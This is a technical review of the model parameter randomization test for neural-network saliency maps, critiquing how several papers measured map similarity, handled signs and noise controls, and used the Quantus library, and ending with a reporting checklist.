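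They found that the maps changed more in ResNet-101 than in ResNet-18 for every method except Grad-CAM, and more in DenseNet-201 than in DenseNet-121 for all five methods. But among pretrained vision transformers, the maps changed more in the smaller one for four of the five methods. These results can't establish that maps of deeper convolutional networks depend more on the learned weights, because the depth of the network also determined how much of it was random. Their comparison of a pretrained ResNet-50 with one trained from scratch avoids this problem, since both have the same layers.

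Koprolin and colleagues ran the cascade from Aurora's decoder, which produces the forecast, back to its encoder, which reads in the weather data. They report that the maps of all four methods they tested had collapsed by the time the encoder was random. This shows that the maps depend on some of the learned weights, but not necessarily on the decoder's, because the maps of a method that ignored the decoder would also have changed by the last step. They report that similarity fell along the way but give no values for the earlier steps, which could reveal such a method.

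HiT shows the clearest change at the first step of the cascade, where randomizing the classification layer brought both correlations below 0.5. They then leveled off. The formula predicts a change at this first step. Patch $p$'s score is $w_c \cdot u_p$, where $w_c$ holds the classification weights for class $c$ and $u_p$ is what the patch adds to the class token, so randomizing $w_c$ changes the score.

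### What the scores measured

Zimmermann and Loho claim that SplitCAM and SplitGrad have substantially lower similarities than all the baseline methods, particularly in Spearman correlation and SSIM. These are their averages, with ranges where they tested several versions:

| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
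| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM (6 versions) | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| SplitGrad (6 versions) | 0.677 to 0.795 | 0.149 to 0.711 | 0.091 to 0.306 |
| SplitLRP (4 versions) | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |

The claim holds only for SSIM. Gradient times input had a lower Spearman correlation than every version of SplitCAM and SplitGrad. By HOG similarity, eleven of the twelve versions changed less than every baseline except deconvolution.

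The SSIM results are also doubtful, as the row for SplitLRP shows. Its pixels kept their order almost perfectly, yet SSIM fell to about 0.5. A change of scale could produce this. If randomization multiplies every score by a positive number $k$ and one leaves out the small constants, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \left(\frac{2k}{1+k^2}\right)^2$$

For $k = 0.4$ this is 0.48, although the map would look the same once stretched to the full range of brightness. The paper doesn't say whether the maps were on a common scale. If they were not, the low SSIM of SplitCAM and SplitGrad could come partly from the same effect. Most versions of the two methods do pass if the test is treated as yes-or-no, because the ranking of the pixels changed a great deal. But one version of SplitCAM still had a Spearman correlation of 0.729 at layer 12, compared with 0.194 at layer 14, so anyone reporting whether SplitCAM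 passes has to name the layer.

The gradient's Spearman correlation of 0.416 was probably computed on absolute values. Zimmermann and Loho ran most baselines with the default settings of Captum, a library of saliency methods, and Captum's gradient method returns absolute values by default. If so, the 0.416 can't be compared with the 0.082 for gradient times input, which keeps its signs.

"Absolute correlation" could cause similar confusion with HiT. It can mean correlating the absolute values of the scores, as Adebayo and colleagues did, or correlating the signed scores and dropping the sign of the result. In the earlier five-pixel example, the first method gives 1.0 and the second gives 0.1. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* says that it follows the 2018 method, which suggests the first meaning, but it also refers to an "absolute Pearson correlation coefficient", which suggests the second.

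If HiT's curves show the absolute value of a signed correlation, unrelated weights would not bring them to zero. If the patch contributions $u_p$ vary equally along seven directions and not at all along any other, the absolute correlation between maps from two independent random sets of classification weights averages about 0.31. With fewer directions, the average is higher. A curve that levels off below 0.5 could therefore mean that some of the original weighting remains or that none does. Comparing the maps from two random classification layers would help distinguish these cases.

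Jeanneret and his co-authors take the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't show this, because an unfaithful map can also pass. HiT's design is better evidence for the claim, because the scores in its map add up to the logit.

Cedro and Chlebus dropped the sign of the correlation, so their measure gives a map with every sign reversed the same score as an unchanged map. Their networks separate two classes. If such a network has a single output, the map for one class is the negative of the map for the other, so the measure would not detect a complete switch from one to the other.

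Koprolin and colleagues mainly measured how much of the map was left. After full randomization, the maps from integrated gradients, RISE and ViT-CX collapsed to nearly constant values in all 15 runs, and the gradient maps did so in 10. RISE blurs random regions of the input and records how the forecast changes, and ViT-CX does the same with regions that the model represents in similar ways. The average energy ratio ranged from about 0.00006 for integrated gradients and RISE to 0.0007 for the gradient.

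A tiny energy ratio shows that the map has shrunk, but its pattern may be unchanged. If every score shrinks to a hundredth of its value, the sum of the squared scores falls to a ten-thousandth, while the correlation with the original map stays at 1. Koprolin and colleagues give a correlation only for the gradient, where it averaged 0.009, so we don't know whether the pattern changed for integrated gradients. A leftover pattern is most likely there, because the method multiplies its averaged gradients by the difference between the weather data and a smoothed copy. Software that stretches each map to the full color range could make such a pattern visible again.

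The shrinkage may be correct, because a faithful map should be close to zero if the random model's forecast hardly responds to the input. We can check this using completeness, which requires the scores of integrated gradients to add up to the difference between the forecasts for the real and the smoothed data. Koprolin and colleagues compared the sum with this difference for the trained model and found that they differed by 0.02 to 2.97 percent. The same comparison for the random models would have shown how much their forecasts still responded to the input.

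### Seeds and controls

*GeoXplain* ran each method 15 times, using five random seeds for each of three forecasts: humidity over the Alps, temperature over the North Atlantic and humidity over the tropical Pacific. If each seed gives the same random model for all three forecasts, the spread over 15 runs covers only five random models. The cascade used two seeds. Cedro and Chlebus used three, with 32 pet photographs for each, but they also retrained the network for each seed, so their spread mixes differences between trained networks with differences between random draws.

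Koprolin and colleagues' results for RISE show why a noise control is needed. They ran RISE on the trained model with two independent sets of random masks. With 32 masks, the two maps had an average correlation of about 0.06, even though the model was the same. With 1,024 masks, the correlation was 0.68. A correlation of 0.06 after randomizing the weights would therefore not show whether RISE with 32 masks depends on the weights.

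Noise could also explain why the deeper convolutional networks in Cedro and Chlebus' study showed larger changes. If deeper networks produce noisier maps, those maps will seem to depend more on the weights even when the dependence is the same.

An edge detector is a useful control for both the code and the result. It doesn't use the network, so its maps before and after each randomization step should have a similarity of exactly 1. Any other value means something besides the weights has changed, such as the image or its preprocessing. One can then correlate the edge map with the method's maps before and after randomization. If both maps resemble the edges about equally, the image probably accounts for much of their similarity to each other. For a method that multiplies by the input, random numbers multiplied by the same input make a closer comparison than an edge map. If the input is a weather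 map, the edge map could mark where humidity or temperature changes most sharply.

### A verdict credited to the wrong paper

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which contains the reporting checklist mentioned earlier, cites the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues as showing that deconvolution fails, but they did not test deconvolution. Their experiments cover the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM, and the appendix adds DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP. Their paper mentions deconvolution only as the method that guided backpropagation builds on.

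The two methods are easy to confuse. Deconvolution also blocks negative signals on the way back through a ReLU, but it ignores whether the unit was active on the way forward:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0] \cdot R^{l+1}$$

Deconvolution does fail the test. Sixt and colleagues found that deconvolution, among other methods, is independent of the later layers' parameters, and *Hidden Monotonicity* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.999 for it. A paper that mentions this failure should cite one of these sources.

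### Running the test with Quantus

Quantus, a library that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, offers the test under the name MPRT. Its documentation lists the defaults as independent randomization for the order, Spearman correlation for the similarity measure and 42 for the seed. These defaults don't run the cascade, which requires setting the order to "top_down". Another option skips the intermediate steps and compares only the trained network with the fully random one.

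For PyTorch models, Quantus calls each layer's own reset function, so the new weights follow PyTorch's default initialization for that type of layer. Weights that don't belong to a layer with a reset function keep their learned values. These include the matrices in PyTorch's standard attention module that determine which tokens a transformer combines, so a "fully random" vision transformer may still contain learned weights. After the last randomization step, one can check for this by comparing every number stored in the model with its trained value.

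Researchers also need to choose deliberately how to treat signs. Zimmermann and Loho used Quantus for other measurements and turned off its conversion to absolute values for all but one of them. Defaults can change between versions, so a report should give the library's version and settings as well as its name.

### What to report

The table below lists what a reader needs to judge a result. The last column gives this information for *GeoXplain*, which describes its test in the most detail of the four papers.

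| Item | What to state | Koprolin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and output | Number of inputs, and the class or other output explained before and after | Three forecasts, each with its variable, altitude and region |
| Layers and order | The layers randomized at each step, by name | Cascade from decoder to encoder, and full randomization; **missing:** the layers in each step |
| Initialization | Distribution and scale of the new weights, and what happened to biases and normalization | **Missing** |
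| Seeds | Number of random draws, separate from the number of inputs | Five for full randomization, two for the cascade |
| Change in output | Logits or forecasts at each step | **Missing** |
| Similarity | Signed and absolute values, and any rescaling | Pearson correlation for the gradient, energy ratios for all methods; **missing:** absolute correlation, and any correlation for the other three methods |
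| Noise control | Similarity of repeated maps from the unchanged network | Repeated runs for RISE, and a baseline of spatial noise; **missing:** the baseline's value |
| Input-only control | Result for an edge detector or for the input times random numbers | **Missing** |
| Curves | Similarity at each step, with the spread over draws | Spread for full randomization; **missing:** the curve for the cascade |
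| Intended use | The task for which the method passes or fails | A check of the software, which does not establish scientific validity |

Koprolin and colleagues have published their diagnostic scripts, so others could fill most of these gaps without writing the test again. The most useful additions would be the random models' forecasts and the correlations for integrated gradients, which would show whether the maps lost their pattern or only their size. The next most useful would be the values at the first step of the cascade, where only the decoder is random.
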